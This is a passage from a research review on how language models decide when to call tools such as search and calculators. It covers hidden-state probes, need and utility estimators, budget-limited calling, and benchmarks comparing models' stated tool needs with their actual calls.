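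On the 450 tasks that need three linked steps, the probe cut Qwen3-4B's tool calls by 75%, from 1,719 to 437, and raised its accuracy from 82.1% to 85.3%. The paper compares this with the most accurate prompt among those that cut calls by at least 20%, which scored 83.9% with 636 calls. However, the instruction to use tools sparingly scored 83.6% with only 83 calls, so the probe's advantage here is small.

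### Fewer searches, but not because of the probe

The researchers then tested Qwen3-4B on six sets of factual questions from Search-o1, a framework in which a model searches the web as it reasons. They trained a new probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half. The table gives accuracy and total searches on 250 questions per set (63 for Bamboogle). The middle column gives the results when the model was told in the prompt that tool use is mandatory.

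| Question set | Neutral prompt | Tool use mandatory | Probe, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.8%, 263 | 44.8%, 252 | 42.0%, 248 |
| TriviaQA | 69.6%, 344 | 68.8%, 289 | 69.2%, 275 |
| HotpotQA | 26.0%, 802 | 26.0%, 367 | 28.8%, 404 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 36.4%, 670 | 36.0%, 312 | 39.2%, 297 |
| Bamboogle | 25.4%, 188 | 30.2%, 78 | 34.9%, 87 |
| MuSiQue | 19.6%, 829 | 20.4%, 362 | 20.4%, 431 |

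The probe's largest reduction in searches, 56%, was on 2WikiMultihopQA. But a prompt requiring the model to use the tool cut searches on that set by 53%, and it saved more searches than the probe on HotpotQA, Bamboogle and MuSiQue. With the neutral prompt, the model searched two or three times per question on these four sets. A prompt that requires a search can hardly work by identifying questions that don't need one, so most of the saving must come from fewer repeated searches.

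The probe was still more accurate than the mandatory prompt on three of the four sets, by about three to five points. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, the gap was only seven or eight questions out of 250. The threshold for each set was also the one that performed best in the test results.

### Transfer, fine-tuning and stated confidence

A probe is easier to use if it works on tasks it wasn't trained on. Within each of the three categories, Sun and colleagues trained probes on three of the five single-step environments and tested them on all five. The trade-offs were close to those of the full probes, but the probes had already been trained on three of the five test environments. A harder test was to apply the When2Tool probe directly to the Search-o1 questions, where it reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80, compared with 0.95 for the same model on When2Tool. Some of the signal carries over,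 but much of it is specific to the benchmark.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same information did not reliably reduce tool calls. The training target for each task was the model's own direct answer if it was right, and otherwise its full solution with the tool.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, none | 88.2% | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT on 900 examples | 91.0% | 0.98 |
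| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 79.5% | 1.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT on 900 examples | 81.7% | 1.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, none | 89.2% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT on 900 examples | 91.3% | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT on 6,000 examples | 90.0% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, LoRA on 6,000 examples | 89.6% | 0.94 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made all three models more accurate, but only the smallest made clearly fewer tool calls. More examples didn't help. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this result is about their recipe rather than SFT in general. Xu, Wang and colleagues did reduce calls on arithmetic and trivia with confidence-based alignment.

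The probe also beat three measures of Qwen3-4B's own confidence when each was used to choose between the same two opening sentences. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% with the model's probability of answering "no" when asked whether it could solve the task alone, and 85.6% with its probability of starting a tool call. Asking the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 produced many ties, so it allowed only coarse control over the number of calls. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on 900 labelled tasks and the other methods had no such training.

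### MeCo

An earlier system, MeCo, also reads internal representations, but it judges the model's stated decision. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, trained its probe on contrasting instructions rather than on the model's successes and failures:

1. A stronger model writes questions about tool use, each with a yes-or-no decision and a short explanation.
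2. The model being probed processes the same text under two instructions. One describes an assistant that is constantly aware of its limits, and the other an assistant that often isn't.
3. The researchers subtract one set of activations from the other and find the direction along which the differences vary most. This direction is the probe.

For a real query, the model first answers "yes" or "no" to whether it needs a tool, and the probe scores that word. Correct "yes" answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones, while correct "no" answers tend to score lower than incorrect ones. MeCo therefore uses a separate threshold for each word to decide whether to trust the answer.

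The main test was Metatool, a set of 1,040 queries labeled by whether they need a tool. The table shows the share of correct decisions with a short prompt. The middle method only applies a threshold to the model's probability of outputting "yes".

| Model | Model's own answer | Probability of "yes" | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.3% | 62.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68.8% | 73.7% | 79.6% |
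| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 73.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 80.8% | 80.8% | 82.3% |

MeCo helped most with Llama 3 8B before fine-tuning. It raised that model's accuracy by 15.7 points with a short prompt, but by only 3.1 with a longer prompt that explained the reasons for using tools and gave examples. Fine-tuning on 4,000 examples raised accuracy more than MeCo did, and adding MeCo after fine-tuning helped little. However, the fine-tuned Llama did worse than the original on some unfamiliar tasks. On queries that came with one possible tool, fine-tuning lowered its accuracy with the short prompt from 80.3% to 61.0%, and MeCo then raised it to 70.3%.

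These figures can't be compared with Sun and colleagues' results. Metatool gives every model the same labels, and MeCo's tests measured only the yes-or-no decision, without running a tool or checking a final answer. Some labels are also doubtful. One Metatool example in the longer prompt marks "How's the weather in London right now?" as needing no tool.

### Need or difficulty

A probe could predict failure without detecting any representation of the model's own abilities. Many of When2Tool's hard tasks have visible signs of difficulty, such as twelve-digit numbers, invented names and custom ciphers. The hidden state contains detailed information about the prompt, so a probe may only need to detect signs like the long numbers.

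An AUROC around 0.9 doesn't rule this out. Bulut's *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) examined claims that a model's activations early in an answer can predict whether it will succeed. A measure of problem difficulty that ignored the answer reached 0.873 on 192,000 answers from DeepSeek R1. In a smaller test on competition problems, a baseline that used only facts known before the answer began, such as the problem's difficulty level and length, reached 0.83. Adding early internal signals raised this to 0.85, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Bulut concludes that such probes should be compared with a baseline that uses only the question. Sun and colleagues don't report one.

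Within a single difficulty level, the probes still reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, because the difficulty level can't explain those scores. The type of task might, since a model may recall the year of a treaty but be unable to compute a hash.

The second result comes from a control in which Sun and colleagues trained another probe on Qwen3-4B to separate easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's own successes and failures, and ran it through the same system. At a threshold of 0.3, this difficulty probe reached 85.5% accuracy with 0.64 calls per task, while the need probe at 0.5 reached 88.5% with 0.58 calls. The labels based on the model's own results therefore seem to add information beyond the three difficulty levels. But the difficulty probe was trained on only 600 tasks, none of them medium, which could account for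 part of the gap. The researchers say the test doesn't show that their need probe is independent of visible signs of difficulty.

Other work suggests that activations contain more than the wording and length of the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with predictors that saw only the question's words or its length. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.64 for the words and 0.61 for the length. On coding problems the gap was much smaller, and for one model the words did slightly better than the probe. The activations matched human difficulty ratings more closely than they matched the model's own success rate.

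That study found that prediction got harder as models reasoned more. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from low to high increased its accuracy on mathematics from 86.6% to 92.0%, but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A probe that reads only the prompt may therefore be less useful for models that do most of their reasoning after the prompt.

A router can use any signal that predicts well, but the source of the signal affects who can use the method. Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, which users of hosted models don't have. If the words of the question carried most of the signal, a separate text classifier could make the same prediction for any model.

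### Knowing and acting

Even if the hidden state contains a true estimate of need, the model may not use it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* tested this with two probes, one for whether the model needed the tool and one for whether the model was about to call it. Each probe defines a direction in the model's activations, and the two directions should be similar if the model bases its decision on need. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 70B, just before the first word of the answer, they were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA (1 would mean the same direction).

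The paper interprets this as a gap between knowing and doing. But the result would be the same if the need probe had detected a feature such as expression length, which the model never used as a sign of its own limits. Consistent with this alternative, need was easier to decode for arithmetic, where long expressions look difficult, than for TruthfulQA, where the wording gives few clues to difficulty.

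Changing a model's activations can help show whether the model uses a signal or merely contains it. The researchers shifted the activations along the action direction, which corrected at least 94% of the wrong decisions in seven of eight tests and 66% in the other. They didn't do the same along the need direction, because no output directly shows what a model believes about its need, and they acknowledge that their evidence for this direction remains correlational. One could still test whether shifting activations along the need direction changes the number of tool calls.

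When asked directly whether they needed a tool, four smaller models gave answers that corresponded only weakly to their actual need. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" for every TruthfulQA question.

Experiments that change activations suggest that the prompt strongly influences tool calls. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B tended to call a tool on coding tasks mainly because the prompt explained how to format a call. Without those instructions, it almost never called one. When they were present, changing one verb from "write" to "discuss" could stop the call. Neither change affects whether the model could complete the task without a tool.

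Need does seem to influence the decision somewhat. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found that Qwen3-4B almost never searched when answering questions about obscure subjects, although it got only 29% of them right. Adding a fixed direction to its activations made it search about once per question and raised accuracy to 56%. As the model searched more, the additional searches were mainly for questions about obscure subjects rather than well-known ones. Under their neutral prompt, Qwen3-4B called a tool on only 7% of questions across three kinds of task, whereas it averaged 0.94 calls per task on When2Tool. The tasks differ, but a gap that large suggests a model's tendency to overuse or underuse tools depends heavily on the set-up.

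## Judging calls by need, benefit and budget

A probe can predict that a model will fail without a tool, but the tool fixes the failure only if it returns something useful and the model uses the result well. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 often searched for the wrong entities. They measure need and utility separately, and also examine how well models use a limited number of calls.

### Definitions from three runs

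Each model answers every question under three conditions:

- No tool: the model answers alone.
- Always tool: the model must make a call, but it writes the search query or calculation itself.
- Own choice: the model sees a description of the tool and decides whether to call it.

The definitions compare scores from the first two conditions, *s*(alone) without the tool and *s*(tool) with it. Both scores are between 0 and 1.

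- Need is 1 if *s*(alone) is below a chosen threshold, and 0 otherwise.
- Utility is positive, neutral or negative, depending on whether the tool raises the score, leaves it unchanged or lowers it. The size of the change is the gain, *s*(tool) − *s*(alone).
- Affordability concerns which questions should get a call when the budget allows only *K*. The best choice is the *K* questions with the largest gains, leaving out any that wouldn't gain.

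No score exceeds 1, so the gain from a call can't exceed 1 − *s*(alone). A model that already answers perfectly can't benefit from a call, while one that fails completely may or may not. The basic rule is to make the call when the gain exceeds a threshold. A budget sets that threshold indirectly, because a call used on one question is no longer available for another.

Here are four invented questions, with a need threshold of 0.9:

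| Question | Alone | With search | Need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did a small town's bridge open? | 0 | 1 | yes | +1.0 |
| What did a person with no online record study? | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| What is the capital of France? | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |
| What does a word mean that is also a brand name? | 1 | 0.6 | no | −0.4 |

The model averages 0.50 without search and 0.65 when it always searches. Searching only when the model needs it raises the average to 0.75 with two calls, and searching only when it improves the score reaches the same average with one. If the budget allows a single call, a system that judges calls only by need can't distinguish the first two questions, so half the time it would use the call on the one that search doesn't improve.

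The hindsight optimum is the score a model would get if it called the tool on exactly the questions where its recorded score was higher with the tool. This measure works when the model makes one decision per question. For longer runs, *Eta Given Delta* (2026) defines the utility of each call as how much it changes the chance of solving the task.

### Seven models with web search

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on three search tasks and three calculator tasks. In one search task, the entity task, models described 500 entities taken from chat logs. About half of the entities had no Wikipedia page. GPT-4o split each answer into claims and checked them online, and the score was the share of claims it judged correct. The other two search tasks used 500 real user questions and 314 short factual questions.

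The table gives scores on the entity task, with the share of entities searched in brackets.

| Model | No search | Always search | Own choice | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
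| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

No model came close to its hindsight optimum, but some chose much better than chance. If GPT-OSS-120B had searched for a random 30% of entities, it would have scored about 0.66 instead of 0.72. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85, the same as it would have with random choices.

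Searching can also make a good answer worse. It lowered the scores of about a third of the answers that GPT-OSS-120B had got right without searching. When asked about "Sky Blue", the model first described the colour, and every claim was correct. A search then returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and the new answer scored 0.58.

On the short factual questions, forcing GPT-5.5 to search lowered its score from 0.65 to 0.57. The hindsight figures imply that searching corrected 11% of its answers and turned about 19% from right to wrong. Search raised the scores of all six open models on the same questions, to between 0.62 and 0.76. The drop therefore probably came from how GPT-5.5 used the search results, or from its set-up, which differed from that of the open models.

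### How much of the gap a router could close

The hindsight optimum overstates what better choices could achieve, because it uses the higher of two noisy scores for each question. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, whether or not it searches. No rule for deciding when to search could raise its expected accuracy above 50%. But if the model answers each question once with search and once without, and only the better result counts, its expected score is 75%.

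GPT-5.5's results could contain a lot of this noise. It ran with random sampling, and search barely changed its average. The cases where search helped raised the average by 0.09, and the cases where it hurt lowered it by 0.08. Random variation would produce gains and losses of similar size, but so would a real mix of helpful and harmful searches. The open models ran without random sampling, which removes one source of noise but not errors in GPT-4o's grading.

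A sounder ceiling would use each option's expected score, as *The Capability Frontier* (2026) does for routers that choose between models. Estimating it takes several runs per condition. Studies of related choices suggest that the inflation varies widely:

- *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) looked at choosing how many answers to sample for each problem. Using the same samples to choose and to score overstated the possible gain by 4 to 5 points, out of 14 to 17.
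- Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, found that keeping any correct answer from two or three models added less than 0.6 points beyond the best single choice per question. An earlier study of 11 small models had put this bonus at 3.5 points.

Neither result gives a correction for GPT-5.5's gap of 0.09. Part of that gap can't be closed, but measuring how much requires repeated runs.

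### An exact tool

With a calculator, there is no uncertainty about what the tool will return. In one calculator task, the model has to multiply two to eight numbers. In the table, "useful calls" is the share of problems that the model got wrong on its own but right with the calculator.

| Model | Alone | Always calculator | Own choice | Useful calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (66% calls) | 1% |
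| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 (61%) | 10% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 (100%) | 22% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 (97%) | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 (100%) | 58% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 (11%) | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 (100%) | 0% |

For the first five models, need and utility are practically the same, since the calculator fixes every error. Their only mistake is making unnecessary calls, which lowers efficiency but not accuracy. Mistral and Llama still get answers wrong with an exact calculator because they can't use it properly. When Llama had to square 1,000 large numbers, it got all of them wrong both with and without the calculator.

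The same separation appears on GSM-Hard, a version of the GSM8K word problems with large numbers that Gao and colleagues made for PAL. Requiring the calculator lowered the scores of six of the seven models. Mistral fell from 0.52 to 0.28. Llama fell from 0.18 to 0.02, because the calculator corrected 10 wrong answers but made 219 correct ones wrong. Even the hindsight optimum was only 0.76 for GPT-5.5, the best model.

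The dataset may explain part of that low ceiling. *MARIO* (2024) points out that replacing the numbers can produce negative ages or fractions of people, and that a model which rejects or rounds such results gets no credit. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, that model counts as needing a calculator, even though a calculator can't help it.

### Stated need and actual calls

Wu and colleagues also asked the models, without describing any tool, whether they needed help or knew the answer. Small changes to the question noticeably changed the replies. Models that said they needed help usually called the tool when they had one, but in many cases models reported a need and didn't call it, or reported no need and did. On GSM-Hard, GPT-5.5 rarely said it needed help, yet it sometimes used the calculator after saying it didn't.

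Such a mismatch can be sensible. A model may decline to search for something it doesn't know because a search is unlikely to find it, or use a calculator to be safe. Wu and colleagues treat each call as a sign that the model expects a benefit, though the call could also come from habit.

Comparing calls with actual results is more informative. In a repeat of the entity task with Perplexity's search engine, searching improved GPT-OSS-120B's answers for 173 entities, but the model searched for only 79 of them. It also searched for 65 of the 327 entities where searching didn't help.

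### Spending a limited budget

To test affordability, Wu and colleagues told the models they had a budget of $10,000 for 500 questions and varied the price per call. At $25, for example, the budget covers 400 calls. One version of the prompt stated how many calls remained, and the other left the model to calculate this number.

Most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they still overspent. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to its budget, while Gemma and Qwen3-30B-Instruct often exceeded theirs even at more than $50 a call. When the prompt didn't state how many calls remained, no model controlled its spending.

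The models also chose poorly which questions to use calls on. The test compared the gains from only the first *K* calls with the *K* largest gains among all 500 questions. A model that sees questions one at a time can't compare the current gain with later ones, so even perfect judgement of each question would fall short of the optimum.

Wu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS, Llama and Mistral could sometimes identify the most valuable question when they had only one call. The same problem means this was probably luck, because the result depends only on the first question the model searched for, before it had seen the rest.

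### Ranking questions by predicted need

The latent need estimator is a small neural network. Like the probe in Probe&Prefill, it predicts need from the model's activations before the answer begins, but its prediction replaces the model's own decision about whether to make a call. The questions are split into fifths, and the predictions for each fifth come from a network trained on the other four.

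Under a budget of *K* calls, the system ranks the questions that the estimator marks as needing help and makes calls for the top *K*. If the estimator marks fewer than *K*, the remaining calls go unused. Each budget column below gives the score from the model's own calls, then the score from the estimator's.

| Model and task | No tool | 20% budget | 40% budget | 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
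| Qwen3-30B-A3B, multiplication | 0.42 | 0.54, 0.62 | 0.66, 0.82 | 0.90, 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, entities | 0.61 | 0.68, 0.66 | 0.72, 0.72 | 0.72, 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, user questions | 0.53 | 0.54, 0.53 | 0.57, 0.53 | 0.57, 0.50 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, entities | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.73 | 0.70, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.79 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, GSM-Hard | 0.52 | 0.51, 0.48 | 0.51, 0.43 | 0.51, 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM-Hard | 0.18 | 0.14, 0.17 | 0.12, 0.16 | 0.04, 0.11 |

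The estimator did best in the first row. Qwen3 solved 42% of the problems alone, so tool calls on another 20% could raise its score to at most 62%, which the estimator achieved. The problems also differ visibly in length, so ranking them by length might have worked about as well.

But the model's own score in that row is a weak baseline. Qwen3 called the calculator on nearly every problem, and the test kept only the earliest calls. Choosing 20% of the problems at random would also have given about 0.54. The estimator also had the advantage of ranking the whole set before any calls were made, which a system answering live users couldn't do. A live system could set a threshold using earlier questions, but it might then run out of calls or leave some unused.

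On the search tasks, the six open models provide 18 comparisons at each budget. The estimator scored higher in 10 and lower in three at the 20% budget, higher in 11 and lower in five at 40%, and higher in 10 and lower in six at 80%. Some of its wins came simply from making more calls. For example, Mistral never searched for entities on its own, so almost any policy that searched would have beaten it.

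An estimator of need can lower a model's score, as it did for Mistral on GSM-Hard. Mistral scored 0.52 without the calculator and 0.51 when it decided for itself when to use it, which it did on 5% of the questions. When the estimator chose the calls, the score fell to 0.43 with budgets of both 40% and 80%. Answers in this task are either right or wrong, so a call can't harm an answer that was already wrong. The drop from 0.52 must therefore come from questions that Mistral could solve alone but got wrong with the calculator, after the estimator wrongly marked them as needing it. If Mistral had used the calculator well, the estimator's errors would only have led to unnecessary calls.

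On GSM-Hard, using the estimator to decide when Llama called the calculator beat leaving the decision to Llama at every budget, but it never matched Llama's score without the calculator. The best policy was to almost never call it. Estimating need can't reveal this, because Llama fails most of the questions alone and so appears to need help.

### Predicting the benefit

An estimator of utility should in principle avoid these losses. Wu and colleagues trained two versions to predict whether a search would improve the answer, one using only the question and the other using both the question and the tool's description. The table gives their average AUROC across the six open models. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

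| Task | Need | Utility, question only | Utility, with tool description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| User questions | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Short factual questions | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Need was easier to predict in all three tasks, though only slightly in two of them. These values are still well below the 0.89 to 0.96 that Sun and colleagues report for need on When2Tool. Difficulty is often visible in When2Tool's prompts, but it is much harder to judge from an entity's name.

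Need depends only on the model and the question. Utility also depends on what the search returns and how the model uses it. The model can't learn from a general description of the tool that a search for "Sky Blue" will bring up a football club, so it isn't surprising that adding the description helped little.

Utility labels are also noisier, because each one compares two imperfect scores. On the entity task, scores were grouped into three bands (below 0.1, 0.1 to 0.9, and above 0.9), and an improvement counted only if the answer moved up a band. A rise from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore counted as no benefit. With Perplexity's search engine, GPT-OSS-120B benefited on 173 entities according to the labels, while the hindsight optimum, which counts any rise, included searches for 307.

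Routers that choose between models have a similar problem. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 methods on five benchmarks and found that many reached about the same accuracy, far below the optimum. More training data and larger encoders helped only modestly. The paper suggests giving routers evidence from a first attempt, because the question alone may not show how hard it is for a particular model. For tool calls, the equivalent might be a draft answer or a quick look at the search results, but both take some of the time or money that routing is meant to save.

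### Judging a tool unnecessary and calling it anyway

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, built a benchmark to test whether models' tool calls match their own judgements of what they need. It has 1,076 tasks:

- 310 that require tools, for example to get live or private data
- 398 that require none, such as translation or summarising
- 368 that combine both kinds of work

In one test, the model sees the task and the available tools and marks which tools are essential, without using them. In the other, it does the task and can call any of the tools. The score for each test is the number of tools that the model's set and the correct set have in common, divided by the number that appear in either set. If a task needs no tools, a single call gives a score of zero.

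The first two columns of figures below show the average share of needed tools that models left out on tasks that require tools. The last two show the share of tasks requiring no tools on which models chose one anyway.

| Model | Left out when judging | Left out when acting | Needless when judging | Needless when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3% | 19% | 6% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 6% | 32% | 67% |
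| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 2% | 4% | 55% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2% | 14% | 63% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1% | 3% | 67% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 1% | 43% | 92% | 55% |

All 18 models in the study recognised almost every case that required a tool, though some then failed to call it. They did much worse when no tool was required. GPT-5 judged tools unnecessary on 94% of those tasks but called one on 41%. On the mixed tasks, the best model, GPT-5.5, was right in both tests only 14% of the time.

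Li and colleagues interpret the gap between judging and acting as a failure to act on knowledge, but differences between the prompts may explain part of it. The judging prompt tells the model to reject a tool if its own abilities are sufficient, while the acting prompt contains only the task. A model could therefore reject a translation tool when judging and call it when acting without being inconsistent, because a tool can be convenient even when it isn't needed.

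It is also unclear how many of the calls counted as needless really were. The researchers decided which tools a task required by applying a six-part checklist to each tool, with criteria such as live data and heavy computation. They did not check whether each model could do the task without tools. Nine models called a tool on more than three-quarters of the tasks judged to require none, and all nine completed at least 83% of those tasks correctly. Seven models made no call on more than 40% of these tasks, and six of those seven completed 61% or fewer correctly. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the calls helped, but it is a good reason not to count all the calls as overuse.
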